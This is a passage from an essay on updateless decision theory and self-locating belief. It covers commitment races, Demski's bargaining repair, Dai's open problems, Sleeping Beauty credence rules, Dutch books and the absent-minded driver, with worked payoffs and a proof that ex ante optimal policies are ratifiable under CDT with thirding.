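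Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on a version of UDT for logical uncertainty, has argued that this trade-off is fundamental. Acting on a learned fact helps the agent in many situations, most of which it can't foresee, but it can also spoil coordination with the agent's counterfactual selves or let another player steer the agent's choice. Whether the agent should act on each fact depends on which situations it will meet, and it may know very little about those. Many theories between full updating and full updatelessness have the agent update on some facts and not others, and Soto doubts that any simple rule picks out the best one.

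Games between updateless agents show how much an agent can lose by choosing early. Suppose Alice plays Chicken against another agent like herself instead of a predictor. Each wants to commit to daring before it learns anything about the other, because an agent that learns its opponent has already committed can only back down. With the earlier payoffs, committing looks better than backing down if the chance of a crash is below 10%. If both agents think it is, both commit and both lose 10. More thought would have corrected their estimates, but each had a reason to commit before thinking further. This is known as a commitment race.

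UDT doesn't require ignorance, since an agent that chooses by policy can usually look at free evidence without loss. But this doesn't answer Soto's main point. The agent uses its prior to plan how it will respond to the evidence, so if it formed the prior hastily, the plan will be hasty too. It can't choose a policy of thinking more in just the right cases unless its prior already lets it identify those cases well enough.

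### Bargaining between hypotheses

The most developed recent repair changes how much weight each hypothesis gets. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes a machine whose builders have narrowed human values to two possibilities: people value rainbows, or they value puppies. The prior gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and the machine will find out within seconds which is right. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

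If each hypothesis counts only what happens in the world where it is true, UDT has the machine make whatever people turn out to value. The trouble comes if each hypothesis also counts what the machine would have done in the other world:

| What each hypothesis counts | Policy | Value if people want rainbows | Value if people want puppies | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own world | Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
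| Its own world | Make what people want | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Both worlds | Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Both worlds | Make what people want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

In the second case, UDT makes rainbows even after the machine has learned that people value puppies. Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The fallback is the policy that an updating agent would follow, which here is to make what people want. Among the policies that leave neither hypothesis worse off, the machine looks for the one with the largest product of gains over the fallback, as in John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. The fallback gives the hypotheses 100 and 90, and no policy gives both of them more, so the machine stays with the fallback and makes puppies for people who value puppies.

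The chosen policy still maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior that represents what the agent believes. So the proposal keeps the form of UDT but changes the prior the agent uses to judge its policies.

One commenter thought plain UDT had the right answer, because if both hypotheses really are indifferent about which world the machine is in, it doesn't matter which is true, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that the builders have true values that they can't yet state, rather than half-valuing each thing, and that making only rainbows would be a catastrophe if those values turned out to be about puppies. They disagree about whether an agent should maximise expected value by its stated probabilities or protect itself in case those probabilities are a poor guide to what it really wants.

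Demski acknowledges a serious weakness in the proposal. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no policy can improve on the fallback under both, so the product of gains is zero for every permissible policy. The lizards cause a similar problem because they reward agents for behaving as an updating agent would, which is the fallback. Paying Omega would leave the agent worse off than the fallback under the lizard hypothesis, so unless the agent can make up that loss under the same hypothesis in some other way, the bargain rules out paying, however improbable the lizards are.

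The result also depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Demski's 2024 essay gives a toy example in which heads and tails are the bargaining parties. You start with $500, and Omega offers its deal five times on one coin. If you agree twice, you end with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails, and no other number of agreements gives a higher product of the two amounts. But this assumes that both sides would have nothing if the bargain failed. If the fallback is to refuse every time and keep the $500, as *Geometric UDT* would set it, the tails side can only lose by paying, so the agent never pays. With that fallback, the agent pays only if both outcomes of the fair coin belong to a single hypothesis, under which each deal has an expected value of $4,950.

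### Dai's doubts

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He thought it had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised, and he listed seven open problems. One was that commitment races can take place within reasoning itself, with no clear way to make an agent updateless about logic. Another was how to define what would follow if a computation gave an output other than its actual one. He also pointed out that UDT assumes an agent can inspect its own source code, which people can't do, so it is unclear how they should reason about whose choices depend on theirs. He thought game theory was more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. The remaining problems concerned selfish values, the source of an agent's preferences when it may be any of several people, and a population in which CDT agents do better than UDT agents.

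Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet once in random pairs, and each can keep $1 or send $3 to the other. If the UDT agents all send, each gets 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 on average. If they all kept their dollar, each would get only $1, so they send. The CDT agents receive the same $2.70 on average and also keep their dollar, so they get $3.70. A CDT agent in this population has no reason to become a UDT agent, which weakens the claim that agents would generally choose UDT if they could rewrite themselves. One reply is that anyone gains when others mistakenly count on their cooperation. That explains the extra dollar but doesn't give the CDT agent a reason to change.

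Dai has also said that he isn't sure whether a person should pay Omega but is more confident that people should build AI systems that would. These views are consistent because a builder chooses before the toss, when the policy that is best by her prior is also the one she expects to do best. She still has to decide which prior to give the system, and in Demski's essay even the defender of UDT ends up wanting the system to learn which prior its builders would endorse.

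## Choosing when one may be any of several copies

A prior assigns a probability to each possible world, but not to each position the agent might occupy within it. This rarely mattered in the earlier cases, because the agent could usually tell which position was its own. An agent that might be any of several copies has to divide its credence among positions as well as worlds. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, and some of their rules can lead each copy to accept a bet that the original person would have wanted all the copies to refuse.

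### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga set out the standard example in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. She knows the whole plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

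*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) quotes Elga's short arguments for two answers. The first is that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she knew that she would wake up, so waking tells her nothing new and her credence should still be 1/2. The second is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of her awakenings would follow heads, so her credence that this is one of them should be 1/3. Halfers, such as David Lewis, give the first answer, and thirders, such as Elga, give the second.

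Thirders and halfers may each be right about a different question. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on Monday morning supports 1/3. But he argues that someone in danger of losing information should revise her Sunday beliefs in the way she expects to be most accurate, which gives 1/2. On his view, a forgetful person can't always both revise her beliefs in the best way and match them to her present evidence.

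### Two rules and their relatives

To apply the two answers to other cases, let P(w) be the prior probability of world w. Let n(w) be the number of positions in w with exactly the agent's present observation, where a position is one person or copy at one time. Thirding gives each of these positions a credence proportional to P(w), so the credence in the whole world w is

P(w) × n(w) / Σ P(v) × n(v),

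where the sum runs over all worlds v. Double halving sets the credence of any world with no such position to zero and scales up the rest, so every remaining world w gets

P(w) / Σ P(v),

where the sum runs only over worlds with at least one such position. It then divides each world's credence equally among its n(w) positions.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Credence in heads |
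|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Double halving | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Double halving is so named because it gives heads a credence of 1/2 again if the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday. The credence stays at 1/2 because both worlds contain a Monday awakening. Lewis thought she should condition her earlier credences on its being Monday, which gives (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. A thirder who conditions in the same way moves from 1/3 to 1/2.

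Writers on self-locating belief also call thirding the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under its main rival, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class, such as all observers or all moments of experience. If r(w) is the size of this class in world w, your credence in w is proportional to P(w) × n(w)/r(w). SSA therefore favors worlds where a larger share of the class is in your position, regardless of how many members that is.

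SSA's answer depends on the choice of reference class, which SIA does not require. If the class contains only positions with exactly your observation, the share of the class with that observation is 1 in every world that has such positions, and SSA gives the same credences as double halving. If Beauty's class instead contains the brief awakenings and her final awakening on Wednesday, when the experiment is over, positions with her present observation make up half of the class after heads and two-thirds after tails, so her credence in heads is 3/7. If the class contains every waking moment of a long life, her credence in heads is close to 1/3.

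Using the narrowest class avoids an arbitrary choice, but *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that it has a strange result. Researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday. They show her the first coin's result on Monday and the second's on Tuesday, but she can't tell which coin she is seeing. If she sees heads, she can rule out only the world with two tails, so double halving gives each of the other three worlds a credence of 1/3. Her credence that the coins match therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and it would fall just as far if she saw tails. It returns to 1/2 when the researchers tell her the day a little later, and she could foresee both changes on Sunday.

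Thirding gives the world with two heads twice the weight of each mixed world, because Beauty sees heads twice there, so her credence that the coins match stays at 1/2. SSA also gives 1/2 if the reference class is all of her awakenings. But if the researchers let her sleep through any day whose coin landed tails, SSA's answer drops to 1/3. What she should believe on seeing heads would then depend on whether they would have woken her to see tails. Halfers can reply that a thirder's credence also changes predictably, from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday. Conitzer thinks this is less serious, since Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday and after heads she isn't awake on Tuesday to have an opinion.

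### The green rooms

Thirding holds up fairly well in these examples as an account of belief, but it causes more trouble when a copy uses it to decide for a group. In *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined an experimenter who makes twenty copies of you and, in effect, tosses a fair coin. After heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms; after tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether to give $1 to everyone in a green room and take $3 from everyone in a red one, and does so only if they all say yes. You care equally about all twenty copies.

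If the copies say yes, they gain 18 − 6 = $12 in total after heads and lose 54 − 2 = $52 after tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of saying yes is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20, so you want the copies in green rooms to refuse.

You then wake in a green room. Thirding gives heads a credence of 90%, because there are nine times as many green rooms after heads as after tails. SSA gives the same credence if the reference class is all twenty copies. Since the others reason as you do, you expect everyone in a green room to give the same answer. Saying yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60, so every copy in a green room says yes.

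Yudkowsky at first suspected that the mistake was adding up gains over a varying number of green-room copies. But the same reversal occurs if the agent cares only about paperclips, and a yes creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. Saying yes is then worth −1 paperclip before the toss and +0.6 after waking in a green room, although the number of copies doesn't affect how many paperclips are at stake.

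The formula for thirding shows where the reversal comes from. Let T(w) be the total payout in world w if everyone in a green room says yes. Before the toss, the value of saying yes is the sum of P(w) × T(w). After waking, the agent instead calculates

Σ P(w) × n(w) × T(w) / Σ P(w) × n(w).

T(w) is already the result of all n(w) copies acting together, so multiplying it by n(w) counts the copies twice, once in the credence and once when the agent treats its choice as made for all of them.

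The reversal disappears if either count is removed. Suppose each copy in a green room takes credit for an equal share of the payout, which is 1/18 after heads and 1/2 after tails. The n(w) in the credence then cancels the n(w) in the share, and saying yes is worth −$2, which is the original −$20 divided by the expected number of copies in green rooms, 10. Alternatively, a copy can count the whole payout but keep its credence in heads at 1/2. Double halving requires this credence because there are green rooms in both worlds.

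| Credence in heads | Payout counted | Calculation | Value of saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All of it | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 | +$5.60 |
| 90% | An equal share | 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 | −$2.00 |
| 50% | All of it | 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 | −$20.00 |
| 50% | An equal share | 0.5 × 12/18 − 0.5 × 52/2 | −$12.67 |

The method in the bottom row doesn't count the copies, and it gives the right answer only by coincidence. If the copies gained $60 in total after heads and lost $40 after tails, saying yes would be worth $10 before the toss, but this method would value it at −$8.33.

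The −$2 follows arithmetically from the equal-share assumption, but that assumption needs its own defence. Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that responsibility might divide in this way, and Yudkowsky disliked the idea. When the copies must be unanimous, a single yes decides the whole payout if everyone else in a green room says yes, and nothing otherwise, so it doesn't cause an equal share. Each copy would cause an equal share if the experimenter acted on each answer separately, so that each answer determined 1/18 of the payments after heads and half of them after tails. A follower of CDT who uses thirding would then arrive at −$2 without having to assume equal shares. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives a general result for such additive problems.

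The reversal also occurs without copies. In a variant from *SUDT*, Omega gathers a million different people who all want humanity to survive, and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. Omega asks everyone to choose between H and T if the coin lands heads, but asks just one randomly chosen person if it lands tails. Humanity survives if everyone Omega asks names the side that came up. A policy of answering T succeeds 99.9% of the time.

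Suppose Omega asks you. It was certain to do so after heads but had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so after tails, so the odds move from 999 to 1 against heads to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. This is ordinary updating, because you are a particular person whom Omega might not have asked. Double halving gives the same result, since it excludes worlds in which Omega passed you over and you therefore never made this observation. If you also assume that everyone else would answer as you do, you will choose H, and humanity will survive one time in a thousand. A UDT agent answers T. An agent can therefore double-count whenever it uses evidence to weight the worlds and then treats its choice as made for everyone with similar evidence.

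### Bets that lose however the coin lands

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. The bookmaker is not allowed to use information that the agent lacks, so Beauty's bookmaker must offer the same bet at every awakening.

Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15 if the coin lands tails and loses $15 if it lands heads. At each awakening, she can take a bet that wins $10 after heads and loses $10 after tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses $5 either way (−15 + 10 after heads, 15 − 10 − 10 after tails). Rachael Briggs described a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. Its Sunday bet wins $15 after heads and loses $15 after tails, and its waking bet loses $20 after heads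 and wins $5 after tails. Accepting every bet also loses $5 either way.

Every version of Beauty considers the Sunday bets fair and will accept one for a few extra cents. Whether her bets together guarantee a loss depends on how she values the waking bet. A follower of CDT considers only the current bet. A follower of EDT treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts at the other awakening, so she counts the tails result twice.

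| Beauty's theory and credence in heads | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, 1/3 | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| CDT, 1/2 | $0 | −$7.50 |
| EDT, 1/3 | −$10 | $0 |
| EDT, 1/2 | −$5 | −$5 |

Adding a few cents to the bets worth $0 makes them worth taking. The EDT thirder then loses to Briggs's book because she counts twice, as the copies in the green rooms did. The CDT halfer loses to Hitchcock's because neither her credence nor her choice accounts for her waking twice after tails. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, reports a proof by Briggs that the other two combinations, the EDT halfer and the CDT thirder, are safe. The proof implicitly assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

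Neither Dutch book shows on its own which credence is right, because each works only against a particular combination of credence and decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer's answer by arguing that CDT doesn't suit the problem. A thirder can answer Briggs's Dutch book by rejecting EDT.

Abramowitz objects that such books assume Beauty maximises her expected dollars, a strategy that can ruin someone who bets repeatedly. He supposes instead that she wants to maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth. If she bets a fraction b of it on tails at even odds each time she wakes, her wealth is multiplied by 1 − b after heads and by (1 + b)² after tails. The best fraction is 1/3, whether she calculates it on Sunday using a probability of 1/2 for heads or on waking using a credence of 1/3. He proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase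 this growth rate can't be Dutch-booked, and gives a Dutch book against a halfer.

But his halfer judges each waking bet on its own, as a follower of CDT would. The waking bet in his book increases her wealth by half after heads and reduces it by about a third at each awakening after tails. A halfer who counted both awakenings would multiply 3/2 by (2/3)², get 2/3, and refuse the bet.

Conitzer's own Dutch book guarantees a loss for followers of EDT whichever credence rule they use. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin makes her Monday room white or black. A second coin makes her Tuesday room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, she can take a bet that wins $22 if the second coin lands on "grey" and loses $20 if it lands on "opposite". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can take another bet that wins $9 if the second coin landed on "opposite"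 and loses $24 if it landed on "grey". If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 however the coins land.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three worlds remain possible, each with one white awakening, so thirders and halfers both assign "opposite" a credence of 2/3. White and black are symmetrical, so a follower of EDT takes her choice in the white room as evidence of what she does in a black one. The waking bet then seems worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +$4, and she accepts. A follower of CDT counts only today's bet, values it at −$2 and refuses. Under the prior, always accepting the bet is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −$3, so a UDT agent also refuses.

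The follower of EDT goes wrong because seeing white rules out the world with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday. That is the only world in which accepting in a black room costs her money. Double halving therefore protects a follower of EDT only when the choices linked to hers are made after exactly the same observation.

### Whether bets are a test of belief

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) defends combining EDT with anthropic updating, which is vulnerable to Briggs's Dutch book. DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that a rule for forming beliefs is reasonable only if an agent bets well by using it. If that were true, Beauty's credence in heads would have to depend on her decision theory. She should be a thirder if she follows CDT and a halfer if she follows EDT. The objection from double counting also assumes that she cares equally about the payoffs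 to her other copies, so her beliefs about the coin might even have to depend on whether she is selfish. DiGiovanni can think of no other case in which a person's beliefs about the world should depend on her values in this way.

In an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, you give a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, then check it with a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator displays "true". Suppose the universe is so large that a great many copies of you are consulting similar calculators. Some of them will see "true" whether the statement is true or false, so double halving leaves your credence at 50%, while thirding raises it to 99%.

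Suppose you follow EDT, care about all the copies and can win $1 if the statement is true. With a credence of 50%, you would risk up to $99, because 99 times as many copies win if it is true as lose if it is false. With a credence of 99%, you would risk up to $9,801. Double halving therefore leads to sensible bets, but it keeps your credence at 50%, as if you had learned nothing from the calculator. Thirding gives you a sensible belief but leads to reckless bets. Christiano concludes that an EDT agent shouldn't update before calculating expected utility, whereas DiGiovanni would keep the updated belief.

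He also denies that the EDT thirder in Briggs's Dutch book ever makes a mistake. If she can commit on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to accepting only the first. If she can't, she wakes believing that tails is likely enough to make the second bet a good one, and he sees no reason for her to refuse it because of a bet she has already made. This is the time-slice view again, on which the earlier Beauty has no authority over the later one. DiGiovanni accepts that he has no argument against someone who takes choosing by the prior as a basic principle, but a Dutch book was supposed to persuade people who didn't already hold that principle.

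DiGiovanni's positive case for updating starts with the probability that "I" would make observation x in world w. He splits this into the probability that I would exist in w and the probability that, if I did, I would be at a position with observation x. If a first-person viewpoint is equally likely to be at any position, the second probability is the share of positions in w that have x. If I was certain to exist in any suitable world, the result is the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with the widest reference class. If my chance of existing grows in proportion to the number of positions, the result is thirding. A double halver can reply that I could only ever have been the person I am, so my position was not randomly drawn. DiGiovanni thinks this reply has some merit, so his argument supports thirding as a defensible view but doesn't prove it right.

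One commenter compared combining thirding with EDT to mixing purple paint by following two recipes at once, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after. Each recipe works alone, but using both puts in too much red. DiGiovanni answered that thirding is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they aren't two recipes for the same thing. The comparison fairly describes how the bets go wrong, but it assumes that one should aim to bet as one would have wanted to beforehand, which DiGiovanni disputes.

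Wei Dai raised a different worry in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. An agent that expects its future self to act against its present preferences has a reason to make itself updateless and to give up indexical values, preferences that refer to "me" or "now". If such situations are common, most agents in the universe will descend from agents that made this change or were built that way. Dai found it strange that updating on one's own position could be correct if almost no agents would be doing it. DiGiovanni replied that predecessors had bound those agents but not him, so it isn't surprising that he should act differently. An agent that makes itself updateless should also use the prior it has at that moment, so it keeps what it has already learned about its position.

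Dai wasn't sure that it could stop there. Someone might resolve to become updateless one day, after more reflection, and to use today's prior when the day comes. But by then he could also reason that his fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution with an earlier prior if he had known about the idea, and that it was only an accident that he hadn't. Nothing would prevent him from acting as if the boy had made it. Dai added that human minds don't run a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function, so people can't settle the matter by asking what their theory recommends. DiGiovanni agreed about human minds but didn't think this counted against his view, and he saw no accident to correct from his present point of view. Earlier in the exchange, Dai had suggested that updating might be right for people with indexical values, and had said that he was still about as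 undecided as when he wrote *Where do selfish values come from?*

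## Deriving the best policy from beliefs about where one is

The copies in the green rooms voted for a loss because they were counted twice, first by thirding and again when each copy treated its choice as made for them all. A follower of CDT counts only what its own choice causes. If it also uses thirding, it approves of the policy that is best ex ante in a large class of problems, as two economists found with the example of a forgetful driver.

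### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't plan to act differently at each.

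Suppose the driver can't randomise. A plan to exit takes him to the disastrous area and a plan to continue takes him to the motel, so he plans to continue. A driver with this plan passes both exits, so when he reaches one, he gives each a credence of 1/2. Exiting now seems to be worth 2. But if he is a driver who exits, he must be at the first exit, where he should continue, and this brings him back to his original plan.

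Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because the driver has learned nothing and his preferences haven't changed. He already knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent learns how the coin landed.

Now let him toss a weighted coin at each exit and continue with probability c. He gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c², so the plan is worth

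4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The slope of this function is 4 − 6c, which is zero at c = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3, compared with 5/4 for a fair coin. Randomising helps here only because the same instruction can apply twice on one trip. When no instruction can apply more than once, some policy that never randomises is at least as good as any that does.

The coin doesn't remove the puzzle. If c is 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two-thirds of trips, so thirding gives them credences of 3/5 and 2/5. Suppose he considers a new probability p, to use at this exit and at any later one. He calculates its value as

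3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. Switching to 1/3 seems to be worth 9/5 and keeping to 2/3 only 8/5. The one probability that he would never want to revise in this way is 4/9, and judged from the bar, that is worth only about 1.19.

In this calculation, the new choice affects a later turn but not an earlier one. The driver still uses credences based on having continued two-thirds of the time.

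### Controlling one turn at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. Their main point, as quoted by Piccione and Rubinstein in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), is that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given. A follower of CDT reasons this way.

Let c be the probability of continuing that the driver expects to use at the other exit. With thirding, his options look like this:

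| | If this is the first exit (credence 1/(1 + c)) | If this is the second (credence c/(1 + c)) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 4c/(1 + c) |
| Continue | 4 − 3c | 1 | (4 − 2c)/(1 + c) |

At c = 2/3, both actions are worth 8/5, so he gains nothing by deviating from his plan at this exit. If c is lower, continuing looks better, and if c is higher, exiting does. A policy is ratifiable if the agent sees no gain in deviating from it at one position while expecting to follow it everywhere else. The driver's only ratifiable policy is c = 2/3, which is also the best one ex ante.

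It may seem odd that the driver values his trip at 8/5 when he is at an exit, since he valued it at 4/3 in the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. Trips that end at the first exit are worth 0 and include one decision. Trips that go past it are worth 2 on average and include two decisions. In the bar, the driver gives the longer trips a probability of 2/3, but they contain 4/5 of the decisions he can expect to face.

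Piccione and Rubinstein weren't persuaded, and ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances will come up again. They also imagine that he follows a computer program. At an exit, the program lets him replace it with another that continues with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the current program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement would continue with probability 1/3. If the driver thinks that he kept the program at any earlier exit, replacing it seems to be worth 9/5 and keeping it 8/5.

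This shows less than it seems to, because the erase key is a new option with lasting effects, and adding it changes which plan is best. At the bar, the driver can expect a payoff of 1.375 if he plans to press the key a quarter of the time, compared with 1.333 if he plans never to press it. So his wish to press it doesn't conflict with the ex ante view.

### Why the best policy is ratifiable

The match at c = 2/3 occurs because the advantage of continuing over exiting, multiplied by the expected number of visits to an exit, equals the slope of the ex ante utility. The driver expects to make 1 + c visits, and the advantage is (4 − 6c)/(1 + c), so the product is 4 − 6c. For example, at c = 1/2 he expects 1.5 visits. Continuing is worth 2 and exiting is worth 4/3, an advantage of 2/3. The product is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, and the slope is also 4 − 6 × 1/2 = 1.

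The same identity holds whenever an agent may make an observation x at several positions. Suppose it follows policy f, and define:

- r(h), the probability that it reaches position h, where it observes x;
- N, the sum of r(h) over all such positions, which is the expected number of visits;
- V(a, h), its expected utility if it takes action a at h and follows f at every other point.

Now change f slightly, by moving a small probability ε from action b to action a. On each visit there is then a chance ε that the agent takes a where it would have taken b. If this happens at h, it changes the expected utility by V(a, h) − V(b, h). The agent might also switch on two visits or more, but the probability of that is of the order of ε², which is too small to affect the slope. The slope is therefore

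Σ r(h) × [V(a, h) − V(b, h)],

summed over the positions h. Dividing each r(h) by N and multiplying the whole sum by N changes nothing, so the slope is also

N × Σ (r(h)/N) × [V(a, h) − V(b, h)].

Under thirding, r(h)/N is the credence in being at h, and the difference in brackets is what a follower of CDT expects to gain at h by taking a instead of b. So the slope from b towards a equals the expected number of visits times the advantage of a over b under CDT with thirding.

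Suppose f sometimes takes b on seeing x, and a has a positive advantage over b. Moving a little probability from b to a would then raise the ex ante utility, so f is not the best policy. Every policy that is best ex ante is therefore ratifiable under CDT with thirding.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved this in 1997 by differentiating the ex ante utility with respect to the probability of each action. In related work, Briggs showed in 2010 that thirders who follow CDT are safe from a class of Dutch books. Taylor proved a version in 2016 for agents without memory and connected it with UDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the analysis in 2022 and compared it with the corresponding result for EDT. Cooper and colleagues note that all these results concern cases where anything that depends on the agent's policy does so through exact copies of the agent. Extending the results to predictors that work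 in some other way requires a further argument.

In the draft paper *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) objects to basing the choice on ratifiability. If the driver is sure that he continues with probability 2/3, every option at the exit is worth 8/5, including exiting for certain. So he has no reason to choose 2/3 in particular, and it is hard to see how he could have become sure that he would. Ratifiability also gives him no way to compare two other coins if he has left the 2/3 coin at home.

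I think the objection about indifference is right. The driver's present expectations can confirm a policy he already has, but they don't give him that policy if he starts without one. He can also use them to tell which way to adjust any other policy. If he starts at c = 1/2 and raises c a little whenever continuing looks better, he will approach 2/3.

Schwarz also mistakenly claims that no policy would be ratifiable if the first exit led to a motel worth 1. With those payoffs, the ex ante utility is 1 + 3c − 3c², which is highest at c = 1/2. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 2, so that policy is ratifiable.

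The result depends on the driver being able to randomise. If he can only choose outright between exiting and continuing, he prefers whichever he does not expect to do, so he has no ratifiable policy. Piccione and Rubinstein think that the paradox is strongest in this version, and that being rational does not guarantee that the driver can randomise.

### Changing every turn at once

A follower of EDT can reach the best policy without a coin, provided that it uses double halving. It treats its present choice as evidence of what it does every time it observes x. Let g be the agent's policy with some particular response to x filled in, and let a history be one complete course of events. Double halving gives each history z that contains x a credence of P(z | g)/P(x | g), where P(x | g) is the probability of observing x at least once. The expected utility of the response is then

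Σ P(z | g) × U(z) / P(x | g),

summed over the histories that contain x.

The agent's response to x makes no difference to events until the agent first observes x. P(x | g) is therefore the same for every response, and histories in which the agent never observes x contribute the same amount to ex ante utility. So a follower of EDT prefers the response with the highest ex ante utility, given the policy's responses to all other observations.

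The driver is certain to reach an exit, so for him the formula is 4c − 3c², as it was in the bar. If he can't randomise, he compares 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting and keeps to his plan. Schwarz concludes that there is no paradox for halfers.

The beliefs behind this answer are strange, though. When c is 2/3, a halfer's credence that he is at the first exit is 2/3. Supposing that he is there, he must assign a chance of only 1/2 to his coin landing on "continue", although it does so two times out of three. Schwarz's calculation gives the right answer only if it uses this 1/2. If a passenger then told the driver that this was the first exit, double halving would return the chance to 2/3.

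With the other two combinations of credence and decision theory, the driver settles on a worse policy:

| | Probability of continuing | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT with double halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT with double halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* explains why a halfer who follows CDT goes wrong. He gives too little weight to positions in worlds where he makes the same observation many times. In this case he underweights the second exit, so he continues too often. An EDT thirder counts the longer trips twice, as the copies in the green rooms did.

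The argument for EDT assumes that the agent's response to x is no evidence about its response to any other observation. Conitzer's 2015 Dutch book violates this assumption because Beauty takes her choice in a white room as evidence of what she would do in a black one. The derivation could ignore histories without x because the agent's choice made no difference to them. In Conitzer's case, seeing white rules out a world, but that world contains a black room where, by her own reasoning, Beauty also accepts the bet.

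She could avoid the loss by treating "white or black" as a single observation. She then rules out no possible world and values the bet as she would have before the experiment. But this means not updating on the colour of the room, which is close to giving up the first-person method. She would also have to know which of her other choices are linked to this one, whereas a follower of CDT can refuse the bet without knowing this.

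### Ratifiable policies that are not the best

A ratifiable policy need not be a good one. Wei Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for passing both. The driver should obviously continue every time. But if his policy is always to exit, he is certain to be at the first exit. If he continued once, he would exit at the next one and get 0 instead of 1, so he exits. Dai thought this reasoning was plainly crazy.

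The ex ante utility is now 1 − c + 2c², and its slope is 4c − 1. There are three ratifiable policies:

| Probability of continuing | Why he sees no gain in deviating | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exiting is worth 1 and continuing 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | Exiting and continuing are both worth 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | Exiting is worth 0.5 and continuing 2 | 2 |

The middle policy is the worst one available to him. It is ratifiable because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

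EDT with double halving gets this case right because it compares whole values of c and finds that 1 is best. But it can go wrong when the agent has to plan for more than one observation. Suppose the two numbered copies, who earn $10 each if they choose different letters, both choose by tossing a fair coin. Neither copy can do better by choosing another way, because the other will still match its letter half the time. The coin-tossing policy is therefore ratifiable under both combinations, yet it earns an average total of $10, half of what "A on 1, B on 2" earns.

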